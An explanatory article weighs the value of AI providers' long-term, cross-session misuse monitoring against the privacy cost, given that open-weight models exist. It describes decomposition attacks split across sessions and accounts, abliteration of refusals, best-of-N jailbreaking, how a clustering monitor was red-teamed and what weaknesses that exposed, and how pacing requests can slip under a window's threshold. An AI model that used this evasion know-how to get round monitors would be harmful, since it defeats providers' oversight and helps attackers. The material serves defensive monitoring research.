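# The value of long-term misuse monitoring by AI providers when open-weight models are available

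## Hosted models, open-weight models and long observation windows

In long-term misuse monitoring, a company that runs AI models for other people keeps users' requests for some weeks and compares them to look for harmful projects that no single request reveals. Most of these models are large language models, which answer written instructions with text or computer code. Many now also work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Nearly all use of these models is ordinary work, but a small part is fraud, data theft or intrusion into other people's networks, which the companies try to find and stop.

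Whether AI providers can find misuse depends first on where the model runs. A hosted model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. People reach it through an app or an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, publishes its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the weights, alter them and run the model on their own machines. People dispute the value of long-term monitoring because anyone who wants to avoid it can use a model that no company monitors.

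### What a provider can see, and what nobody sees

A provider of a hosted model receives more than the text of a user's questions. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers consumer services such as ChatGPT, the company collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, along with prompts and uploaded files. It also records the IP address (which gives a rough location), the type of device and browser, and the date and time of each request. Anthropic says it collects similar information, including the user's name, email address, phone number and payment information, as well as prompts and the model's answers.

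Businesses mostly use the API, which has different terms. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API traffic, which may contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, automated systems that sort text into acceptable and suspicious. It separately keeps "system data", such as account details, usage statistics and billing records, which it defines as containing no customer content. A business may have thousands of users behind a single account, so the account holder may not be the person writing the prompts.

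The text shows what someone asked for. Account and payment details can tie requests to one person or organisation, or link two accounts to each other. Timing can reveal a burst of near-identical prompts, or activity that does not fit the customer. Such unusual activity matters because some misuse comes from thieves who have stolen a legitimate company's login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes these thefts as hard to detect unless Anthropic can monitor traffic and notice abnormal behaviour.

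Providers can't monitor an open-weight model that someone runs on private hardware. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that there is no API, no logging and no telemetry (the automatic reports that software sends back to its maker). If someone used such a model to help plan a biological attack, there would typically be no way to know. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can remove that training, a process known as abliteration, or download a copy from which someone else has already removed it. The user can also train the model further on specialised material.

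The explainer notes an exception. Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can log requests like any other host. No host can log the requests of an actor who runs published weights on a private machine, and the dispute over long monitoring concerns this case.

### One request at a time, or many together

The simplest safeguard is a single-request check, which judges one request or conversation on its own. A classifier reads the text as it arrives, and the system blocks it or lets it through without needing to keep a record afterwards. Cross-session monitoring compares activity across conversations, days or accounts.

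*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes an operation, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets around the world. A program outside Claude split the operation into small tasks that sounded defensive, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. A network administrator might ask for either on a normal day. But anyone who reads the tasks together and sees that the systems belong to thirty different victims can tell that they are stages of a break-in. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

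Slow-building misuse is harmful work spread over many requests that may each look innocent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives an exact definition of the underlying technique, which it calls a decomposition attack. A sequence of requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ is a decomposition of a harmful goal *h* if all the requests together suffice to reach *h* and no single one of them does. The definition sets no time limit, so someone can send the whole sequence in one ten-minute conversation or over two months from several accounts.

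Pramod and colleagues also describe any monitor by its view, cadence and scoring function. The view is the part of the record the monitor can access, the cadence is when it makes a judgement, and the scoring function turns what is in view into a suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold above which that score triggers a flag. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent people. A single-request check differs from cross-session monitoring mainly in its view. If each piece of a project really is innocuous on its own, a better scoring function does not help much, because the evidence that would reveal the misuse is outside the view.

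How much activity a monitor needs to cover depends on how the attacker delivers the pieces of a task. In the benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built, all the pieces arrive within a single conversation, so a check that covers the whole conversation can include all of them. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on misuse across sessions, compares this with two other methods: sending the whole task in one request, and sending each piece in a fresh session with a new agent. Using fresh sessions defeats any check that stops at the end of a conversation, at least for some models, and *Magnet* treats this as sufficient reason to monitor the entity behind the requests. Brown and colleagues give each piece to a different user account, so even a complete history of one account doesn't include the whole task.

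Cross-session monitoring can therefore cover a longer period, more accounts, or both. Detecting an attack that runs through fifty accounts in an afternoon requires comparing activity across accounts, but hardly any stored history. Long storage matters mainly for detecting one person who works slowly through a single account. Much of what companies write about monitoring does not distinguish between these two cases.

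Both need some storage, though. Brown and colleagues, for example, propose a "stateful" monitor, meaning one that carries information over from one request to the next. It first scores each new request in the ordinary way. Then it converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content lie close together, and groups it with the most similar earlier requests, including those from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. If the provider deleted each request as soon as the model answered it, the monitor would have no earlier requests to group with new ones.

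A provider could detect some misuse by keeping only the verdicts and deleting the text, since several moderate scores in a row carry information. But if a harmful task is split into innocuous pieces, each piece will be judged innocuous, and twenty such verdicts look like a blameless customer's record. The provider needs the content to see how the pieces are connected. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and outputs for a time because it can detect some threats only by analysing them together. The provider doesn't have to store the records itself, however. OpenAI and Anthropic are both working on arrangements in which the customer holds the records and the provider's automated systems examine them there.

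### The observation window and zero data retention

The observation window is the span of past activity that a monitor can examine together. It normally rolls forward each day, adding new traffic and dropping the oldest. The window cannot be longer than the company's data retention period, but it can be shorter. For example, a company may keep thirty days of data and examine only the last two together.

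Suppose someone carries out a project in four steps, three weeks apart, so that the last step comes nine weeks after the first. A 30-day window can hold at most two of the steps, a 55-day window three, and a 90-day window all four.

Those three lengths are close to actual practice. OpenAI keeps its API abuse logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it or where it reasonably needs to prevent harm. According to its *Abuse monitoring* terms for the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts, context and outputs for 55 days to detect violations. Under the *Abuse monitoring* terms for its cloud platform, Google may log a customer's prompts after a classifier has found suspicious activity, and then it stores them for up to 90 days. This period is longer, but logging starts only after the classifier has found something suspicious, so earlier steps that looked harmless may never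 be recorded.

Anthropic likewise keeps the text of a chat for up to two years, and the classification scores for up to seven, when its classifiers flag the chat as a violation. A provider can therefore have years of records on activity that once looked suspicious but only weeks of records on everything else, including slow-building misuse done well enough to avoid suspicion.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, which shrinks the observation window to almost nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents ZDR as a promise to eligible API customers and adds that the safety systems compatible with it had until then evaluated each interaction individually. A customer with ZDR therefore still passes through single-request checks. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* states that, for Claude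 Code, the company processes prompts and responses in real time and does not store them after sending the response.

Providers still keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic makes exceptions to comply with the law or combat misuse, and its ZDR agreements for the API let it keep the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because it is legally required to report them. Businesses need the provider's approval to get ZDR, and ordinary ChatGPT and Claude subscribers do not have it. In June 2026 Anthropic also began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which limits businesses' access to ZDR.

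### The case against long monitoring

A critic of long observation windows can accept everything so far, including that some misuse shows up only when someone reads many requests together. The critic's objection is about who will still send those requests to a hosted model when open-weight models are available.

1. Capable actors expect to be watched. Providers publish their retention periods and write public reports on campaigns they have uncovered, and a state intelligence service or a professional criminal group can read both.
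2. An open-weight model serves them well enough. It may trail the best hosted models by some months, but a harmful project needs only a model that is good enough for the job, and on private hardware that model comes without logs and, after some work, without refusals.
3. So they move. The long window leads to displacement: the actor continues the project by another route, and the harm happens all the same.
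4. Those who stay are careless and would mostly be caught anyway. They ask for harmful things openly, and a single-request check is enough to stop them.
5. Everyone else pays in privacy. The provider holds weeks of confidential work from people who have done nothing wrong.

Therefore long observation windows are not worth their cost.

The conclusion concerns only the extra weeks of monitoring, so someone can accept it and still want a strict check on every request. The step from the first two premises to the third relies on the unstated assumptions that switching to an open-weight model is easy and that actors who switch take the whole project with them. The fourth premise contains two separate claims, one about what sort of people remain and another about how well the short checks deal with them.

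The companies' own accounts support the privacy premise. OpenAI reports that letting the provider retain sensitive content conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. Anthropic heard from customers, especially in regulated industries, who found it difficult to use models with data retention, although they generally understood the security reasons for it. Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and those rules don't allow access by an outside reviewer at an AI company.

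### The opposing case

Defenders of long windows argue that checking requests one at a time misses the worst misuse. Anthropic says sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and immediately discarding the data is not enough. Its examples include state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping that one gets past the safeguards. OpenAI wants to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR), but it agrees that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. The system it was testing also looks for patterns across related interactions, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presents the two companies as rivals on retention.

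Defenders also doubt that capable actors will leave hosted models. The people behind the thirty-target operation used one, and anyone with a hard project has a reason to keep using the best ones. An actor can also combine hosted and open-weight models. In the test attack that Brown and colleagues built, an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, holds the full plan and passes disguised pieces of it to a stronger hosted model, GPT-5.2. The provider can't see the planning, but the pieces still go through its servers, where a monitor that retains enough history could put them back together. Defenders think much of the privacy loss depends on who holds the records and the encryption keys, which providers and customers can change without giving up the long observation window.

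## What "marginal value" means for monitoring

The marginal value of a long observation window is the harm that would happen without it minus the harm that happens with it, given everything else that harmful actors could do. That difference depends on what the provider would do instead. It might do no monitoring, check each request individually and then delete everything, or compare requests over a shorter span, such as two days instead of thirty.

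The marginal value of long-term monitoring is best measured against single-request checks. Almost any system looks valuable compared with no monitoring, because the comparison includes every crude request that a simple classifier would have blocked anyway. Hardly anyone in this dispute defends having no monitoring. A critic of long monitoring windows can accept single-request checks, and Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that cross-session monitoring adds something to those checks.

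The comparison with a shorter window gets less attention. Anthropic says detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", which leaves open whether thirty days is better than seven. Even if cross-session monitoring catches far more than single-request checks, the last three weeks of a 30-day window could add almost nothing. Storing data for those extra weeks further reduces users' privacy, so it needs separate evidence of its benefit.

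### Marginal risk, and the question turned round

Other industries already use this reasoning. One principle in European transport regulation requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the best existing one. In AI, the idea became prominent in the dispute over whether developers should publish model weights at all. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) examines how much risk open-weight models add to what closed models, web search and other existing technology already make possible. For example, an open-weight language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so can public websites. Although the information is dangerous, the model's marginal risk is only what it adds to the risk that already exists.

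The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including who is behind it and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open-weight models add, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show an increase in risk, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

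They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. That was in February 2024, before Anthropic disclosed an operation against thirty targets. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone or a laptop.

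In the software case, Kapoor and colleagues accepted that providers can monitor closed models better, but doubted that providers could reliably identify misuse, since looking for software flaws is also a legitimate job. They warned analysts not to assume that closed models are safer without examining how well their safeguards work.

Assessing long-term monitoring means measuring the effect of adding a safeguard to a hosted model when open-weight models are already available. In 2024, analysts made the reverse comparison, measuring the effect of a new open-weight model when hosted models and their safeguards already existed. They could go wrong by assuming that hosted safeguards work perfectly, while a critic of monitoring can go wrong by assuming that an open-weight model is a perfect substitute for a hosted one. Neither assumption has much evidence behind it. In *Open Technical Problems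 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) still call it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

### Companies already reason this way

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. A company using this reasoning might weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, because stricter safeguards would no longer make the world much safer. The critic of long monitoring windows makes the same argument, with the open-weight model as the competitor.

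OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework* sets conditions for the adjustment. The company would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make such checks well, because a company has to judge both how capable another firm's model is and how good its safeguards are. Both judgements are easier when the competitor is an open-weight model, since anyone can download and test it, and no provider monitors it on private hardware. It is still difficult to show that weaker safeguards would leave total risk unchanged because, as Williams and colleagues point out, two models with different strengths can do more harm together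 than either could alone.

Marginal assessments could also let risk rise gradually, with each company accepting a small increase because the others have accepted theirs. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep." It contrasts marginal assessments with a fixed historical standard, which prevents risk creep but could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises the same concern about comparing each new model with the riskiest models already available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

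The marginal value of a monitoring window is measured against what open-weight models can do, so it can change even when the window doesn't. It falls when a stronger open-weight model is released and rises when a stronger hosted model is. A provider that measured it only once, when the two kinds of model were similarly capable, could drop a safeguard it would soon need.

### Five effects of a longer window

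Suppose a provider lengthens its monitoring window from two days to thirty and announces the change. Several people are each planning to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Suppose someone uses a hosted model to work slowly on a harmful project, and in the fourth week the provider connects the requests and closes the account. Detection is the easiest effect of monitoring for a company to count, but closing the account prevents harm only if it stops or hampers the project.

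A second person reads about the longer window and drops the plan, which is deterrence. A third reads the same announcement and downloads an open-weight model, which is displacement. The provider can't tell these two people apart because neither sends it a request. If a provider bans fewer accounts after lengthening its window, harm may have fallen a great deal or not at all.

A banned user may start again elsewhere, but will have lost time. This delay can matter if the opportunity expires, for example because the victim repairs the flaw or changes a stolen password. It can also discourage people. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure the delay with a red team, a group paid to try to get round the safeguards. Red-teamers who would have been banned keep working, but each ban adds time to their total. A second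 red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks meant to stop banned users from opening new accounts. The developer then compares the total with how much time people planning misuse would be willing to spend.

The remaining effect of monitoring is what the provider learns. Weeks of an attacker's requests may show it the intended victims, the tools and the order of the steps, which it can use to warn the victims or improve its single-request checks. The provider stops getting this information when attackers move to open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, notes that developers who release weights can no longer trace misuse back to its source.

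### Counting successful projects

Detection, deterrence and displacement can all go into one estimate of how many harmful projects succeed:

n × {(1 − m) × [(1 − d) × qH + d × r × qO] + m × qO}

Here *n* is the number of people who attempt a harmful project, and *m* is the share who go straight to an open-weight model, where they succeed at rate *qO*. The rest start on the hosted model, where the provider catches each with probability *d*. Those who aren't caught succeed at rate *qH*. Of those who are caught, a share *r* try again with an open-weight model and also succeed at rate *qO*, while the others give up.

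The window's marginal value is how much adding it reduces this number. Deterrence makes *n* smaller when people never start, and *r* smaller when people give up after losing an account.

The formula resembles the one Clymer and colleagues use to estimate the harm an AI assistant adds. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from a success, then subtract the result for a world without the assistant from the result for a world with it. In their model safeguards slow the actor down, whereas in the formula above they stop some people and move others elsewhere.

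The gap between *qH* and *qO* also has a precedent in "misuse uplift", which Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) define in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with help from a strong, guarded model minus the share that a weak model without safeguards completes. They deliberately chose questions that weak models get wrong, so their benchmark can show that a gap exists on hard tasks, but not how often real harmful projects are that hard.

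The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred people attempt a harmful project, and on the hosted model 20% of those who escape detection succeed (*qH* = 0.20). Half of the people the provider catches try again elsewhere (*r* = 0.5). With single-request checks alone, 10% go straight to an open-weight model and the provider catches 30% of the rest. With the long window, 30% go straight to an open-weight model and the provider catches 50% of the rest. The table shows this window under three sets of assumptions and then shows a worse window.

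| Invented assumptions | Successes without the window | Successes with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model half as useful (qO = 0.10) | 14.95 | 11.75 | −3.20 |
| Open-weight model equally useful (qO = 0.20) | 17.30 | 16.50 | −0.80 |
| Equally useful, and everyone caught tries again (r = 1) | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0 |
| Equally useful, r = 0.5, but m rises to 0.5 and d only to 0.35 | 17.30 | 18.25 | +0.95 |

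In the first row, without the window, 90 people start on the hosted model. Each has a 14% chance of escaping detection and succeeding, plus a 1.5% chance of getting caught, trying again and succeeding, which gives 13.95 successes. The ten who go straight to an open-weight model add one. With the window, 70 people start on the hosted model, each with a combined 12.5% chance of succeeding, which gives 8.75 successes. The other 30 add three.

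Most of that improvement comes from detection. If the provider caught more people but nobody moved, successes would fall from 14.95 to 12.25. Displacement lowers them a little further, to 11.75, because people who move to the worse tool have a 10% chance of success instead of 12.5%.

In the second row, the open-weight model is as good as the hosted one, so displacement offsets part of the gain from better detection. Better detection alone would cut successes from 17.3 to 15.5, but the extra people who move bring the number back up to 16.5, because some of them might have been caught and given up if they had stayed on the hosted model.

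The third row shows the extreme version of the critic's case. Everyone has a 20% chance of success whichever route they take, so the window prevents no harm. This happens only if the open-weight model is a perfect substitute and everyone who gets caught tries again. If everyone tries again but the open-weight model is even slightly worse, the window still prevents some harm, because people who are caught or driven away are left with the weaker model. If the open-weight model is just as good but some people give up when caught, the result depends on how many others the window drives away.

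### How a window can do harm

In the last row of the table, the window increases harm because it drives away many actors and catches few of those who stay. If the share who go straight to an open-weight model stayed at 10%, the slightly better detection would lower successes from 17.3 to 16.85. But that share rises to 50%, which raises successes to 18.25. With detection this weak, the window increases harm once more than about 23% of actors start on open-weight models, compared with 46% for the stronger detection in the second row.

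A provider could cause this result by publicising a long window that its detection system hardly uses. Announcing the window deters some people and displaces others, whether or not the monitoring is any good. In the harmful case, deterrence would cancel the increase if the announcement also persuaded about five of the hundred people to abandon their projects, but those five would be very hard to find in any data.

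Under the same formula, the estimated benefit of monitoring depends on the baseline. In the first row, if everyone used the hosted model when there was no monitoring and the provider caught nobody, twenty projects would succeed. Single-request checks reduce this to 14.95, and the long window reduces it to 11.75. A company that compared its whole system with no monitoring could claim to have prevented 8.25 successes, though the window accounts for only 3.2 of them. If a seven-day window would catch 45% of the people who stay and lead 25% of all actors to go straight to an open-weight model, about 12.4 projects would succeed. Compared with that window, the long window would prevent about 0.7 more successes per hundred attempts, and only this benefit could justify keeping everyone's records for the extra weeks.

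### Finding real values, and what the count leaves out

Researchers can estimate *d* by running disguised attacks against a monitor, though real attackers may behave differently. They can estimate *qO* by giving hosted and open-weight models the same tasks. The values of *m* and *r* are harder to estimate because researchers need to know what people did after learning about the monitoring or losing an account, when the provider can usually no longer observe them. The number of people who never start is harder still.

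*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's gpt-oss with models already available, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to measure how much its release would add to malicious capabilities. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were public. Such tests measure how much help a model can give, but estimating the success rate of real projects from them requires further assumptions.

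The formula counts every success equally, whether it is a small fraud or an attack that shuts down a hospital, which is a serious omission. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) includes the damage from each successful attack, along with the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year and the chance of success. It also models separate scenarios for different actors and targets, and uses ranges instead of single numbers because the estimates are so uncertain.

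Separating groups of users matters because those who move to open-weight models may not be typical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. If the most dangerous people are also the most likely to move, a monitoring window could reduce the number of successful misuse projects while hardly reducing the damage. It could instead reduce the damage proportionally more than the number of projects if only the best hosted models can help with the most damaging ones.

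The formula also treats each person as using either a hosted model or an open-weight one, so it leaves out attackers who combine them. Monitoring the hosted model could stop a project that the formula assigns entirely to open weights.

Finally, a project that succeeds after a six-month delay counts the same in the formula as one that succeeds tomorrow. The formula also omits anything the provider learns from one attacker that helps stop the next. If a provider sees an attacker exploiting a flaw in a widely used program and reports the flaw, the program's maker can fix it for everyone. That would lower *qO* as well as *qH*, so monitoring a hosted model could also hinder attackers who use only open-weight models on their own machines.

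## What long observation windows detect that single-request checks miss

Researchers can measure how much cross-session monitoring adds by running the same attacks through two monitors, one that judges each conversation alone and one that compares conversations, and counting how many attacks each stops. Brown and colleagues published a detailed comparison of this kind in May 2026, using attacks on computer systems.

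At modest false positive rates, the monitor that judged each conversation alone caught essentially every attack contained in one conversation, even when the attacker had divided the task into steps. When the steps came from separate accounts, it caught about 20%. It typically stopped a divided task in a single conversation while the attacker was still gaining access to the system, but an attack spread over several accounts could run almost to its end before the monitor stopped it.

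A better classifier closes only part of this gap. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a classifier made by Meta. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, but only 0.60 on the pieces of divided tasks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for the pieces.

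### How the monitor connects separate requests

A language model can't process every new request alongside everything other users have sent, so the 2026 monitor uses a little compute on every request and reserves more intensive analysis for very few.

1. **Score.** An ordinary safety monitor reads the request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, which puts it close to similar texts.
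3. **Match.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of past activity, whichever accounts that activity came from. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, without duplicates and sorted by score. The system adds up the highest scores and also checks that enough earlier conversations pass a minimum score.
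5. **Review.** A language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious items in the cluster, then allows or refuses the request. This happens only when the request is fairly suspicious itself or the cluster has built up enough evidence.

Weak signals start to count at the fourth step. Suppose the system refuses any request that scores above 0.9 and reviews a cluster when its four highest scores add up to more than 1.8 (the numbers are invented). If a cluster contains four requests from different accounts, each scoring 0.5, a single-request check would let them all through. But their scores add up to 2.0, so the language model compares the requests and can assess whether they belong to one operation.

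Clustering makes this fast enough for live traffic. Comparing a new request with each of *N* stored conversations takes *N* comparisons, and regrouping everything from scratch takes roughly *N*². Comparing the request with the centres of *M* clusters takes only *M* comparisons, and a million conversations might fall into just a few thousand clusters. Brown and colleagues measured almost no extra delay compared with an ordinary monitor for about 99% of requests, while the remaining 1% or so wait for the review.

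The reviewing model has written instructions to treat offensive steps that recur across sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse, and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. It also must not refuse a request just because someone mentions vulnerabilities or bug bounties (rewards for reporting software flaws). According to the instructions, the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

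### How much more it caught

Brown and colleagues inserted each of 50 attack tasks into a stream of harmless conversations from public datasets of coding and web-browsing agents. They repeated this five times with new harmless conversations. A monitor counted as catching a campaign if it refused any of the harmful requests. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which it refused something. Both monitors used the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, as their judge, so the difference between them comes from the added memory.

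| Harmless traffic compared with attack traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught (recall) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Cross-session | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Single-conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Cross-session | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Single-conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Cross-session | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Single-conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |

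The single-conversation monitor does far better here than expected from the 20% above. Part of the difference may be that a monitor gets credit for stopping any one request in a campaign, so even a weak monitor has many chances to succeed against a long campaign.

With 100 times as much harmless traffic and the same false positive rate, the ordinary monitor misses 45% of campaigns and the cross-session monitor misses about 34%, roughly a quarter fewer.

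A provider can also use the cross-session monitor's advantage to interrupt innocent users less often. To catch 85% of campaigns, the ordinary monitor has to interrupt 9.01% of harmless conversations, compared with 4.30% for the cross-session monitor. In a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, one of the sizes in the experiment, that is about 2,450 interruptions compared with 1,170.

Even the lower false positive rates would be a problem on a large service. As Pramod and colleagues point out, misuse is much rarer in real traffic than in a benchmark built to study it. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 belongs to an attack. A million conversations would then contain ten harmful ones, and a monitor with a false positive rate of 1.47% would refuse at least one request in about 14,700 harmless ones. A provider could send flagged conversations to a slower second check instead of refusing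 them, or raise its thresholds and accept lower recall. The headline results don't include false positive rates below 1.47%, so they don't show how much of the advantage would remain at the rates a large provider would need.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, though the table doesn't show this clearly because its rows use different false positive rates. The advantage narrows because more traffic brings more harmless conversations that resemble pieces of an attack and end up in the same clusters. The harmless conversations in the experiment may also have been easier to tell apart from attacks than real ones are. A provider's customers include people whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission, and their ordinary work looks a lot like the pieces of an attack.

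The cross-session monitor also caught attacks earlier. Brown and colleagues counted how many harmful steps an attacker took before a monitor stopped one. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the cross-session monitor reduced the 99th percentile of this count from 37.2 steps to 25.4, or about 32%. Some of that reduction may come from missing fewer campaigns, because each missed campaign was counted at its full length.

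Early detection matters because nobody can recall stolen data, but it is difficult. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor setups on tasks divided within one conversation. Their best designs distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones well, with an AUC of 0.95. But all 17 did poorly when they got credit only if their first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. An earlier flag stops someone who has not yet done anything harmful, and a later one comes too late to prevent the harm.

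### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion score and cluster that the monitor gave each request, and they could clear its memory at any time. An outsider attacking a real provider would have much less information.

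The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Related requests sometimes fell into neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster held enough evidence to trigger a review. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consult several related clusters at once. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and raised the false positive rate, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious items. This second problem matters for long observation windows, which hold more old and ambiguous material.

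Brown and colleagues designed the monitor to detect tasks divided among accounts, but to their surprise, the exercise showed that it also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks. People who write jailbreaks rarely succeed the first time, so they try variations, which resemble each other even when they come from different user IDs. The cross-session monitor can compare these near-copies, while a single-request check examines each odd prompt alone and may not recognise it.

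For both kinds of attack, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often when it had more related activity from other sessions. Extra text from the same conversation helped only up to somewhere between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). So a provider that only gave its monitor a longer view of each conversation would miss much of the benefit.

The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which the testers tried to mislead the reviewing model, and all 29 in which they divided a task within one conversation. These figures are little evidence of how much the monitor adds, because they come without matching figures for the single-conversation monitor, which already caught nearly all tasks divided within one conversation. The six testers also worked for weeks on the same set of exercises, so they may have repeated themselves more than unrelated attackers would.

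Brown and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. An attacker who works hard at it can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. All the background traffic was simulated, and no provider has confirmed the figures on its own customers' traffic. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that monitors of this type fail when a provider cannot link an attacker's accounts, but that a useful defence is possible when requests form persistent, recognisable groups.

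### Many accounts or many weeks

The experiments measure the benefit of comparing more accounts and sessions at once, not of looking further back in time. Brown and colleagues placed each attack at random in a stream of conversations that were in order but had no dates. The improvement from 55% to 65.8% is therefore evidence for comparing accounts. A provider could get that improvement with a window far shorter than thirty days if the attacks finish within a day.

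A longer observation window can detect a slow pattern of requests that a shorter one misses. In a hypothetical case, a monitor reviews an account once it finds six related requests in the window, and one customer sends such a request every week. A 30-day window never holds more than five of them, so the account is never reviewed, even if the customer continues for a year. With a 60-day window, the account is reviewed when the sixth request arrives, 35 days after the first.

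The window has to cover the time from the first of the required requests to the last. That time is the number of requests required, minus one, multiplied by the gap between them:

| Gap between relevant requests | Days needed for 2 requests | Days needed for 4 requests | Days needed for 6 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 days | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 7 days | 7 | 21 | 35 |
| 14 days | 14 | 42 | 70 |

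A 30-day window covers most of these cases. A 60-day window adds only two, the weekly case with a threshold of six and the fortnightly case with a threshold of four. The value of the extra month depends on how many real projects move that slowly, which can't be determined from this arithmetic.

The window length needed also depends on how many earlier related requests a monitor must see before it blocks a new one. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only one. With the false positive rate held below 0.2%, recall fell from 77% when the monitor required one earlier request to 73% with two and 51% with three. A monitor that can act on a single earlier request would catch the weekly customer with a window of little more than a week. A monitor that recognises related requests better can therefore work with less stored history.

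Longer windows also produce more false positives. Suppose a monitor sends an account for review after six similar requests, and a security researcher makes one every two weeks as part of her ordinary work. A 30-day window would include two or three of her requests, and a 60-day window four or five. A 90-day window would include at least six, so her account would be sent for review although her behaviour hadn't changed. A provider that lengthens its window therefore has to raise the threshold or look for better evidence than a count, and a higher threshold would miss some of the slow projects that the longer window was meant to catch.

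A longer window can still slow down someone who knows the rule. To stay below six related requests in any window, that person would have to work about half as fast if the window were 60 days instead of 30.

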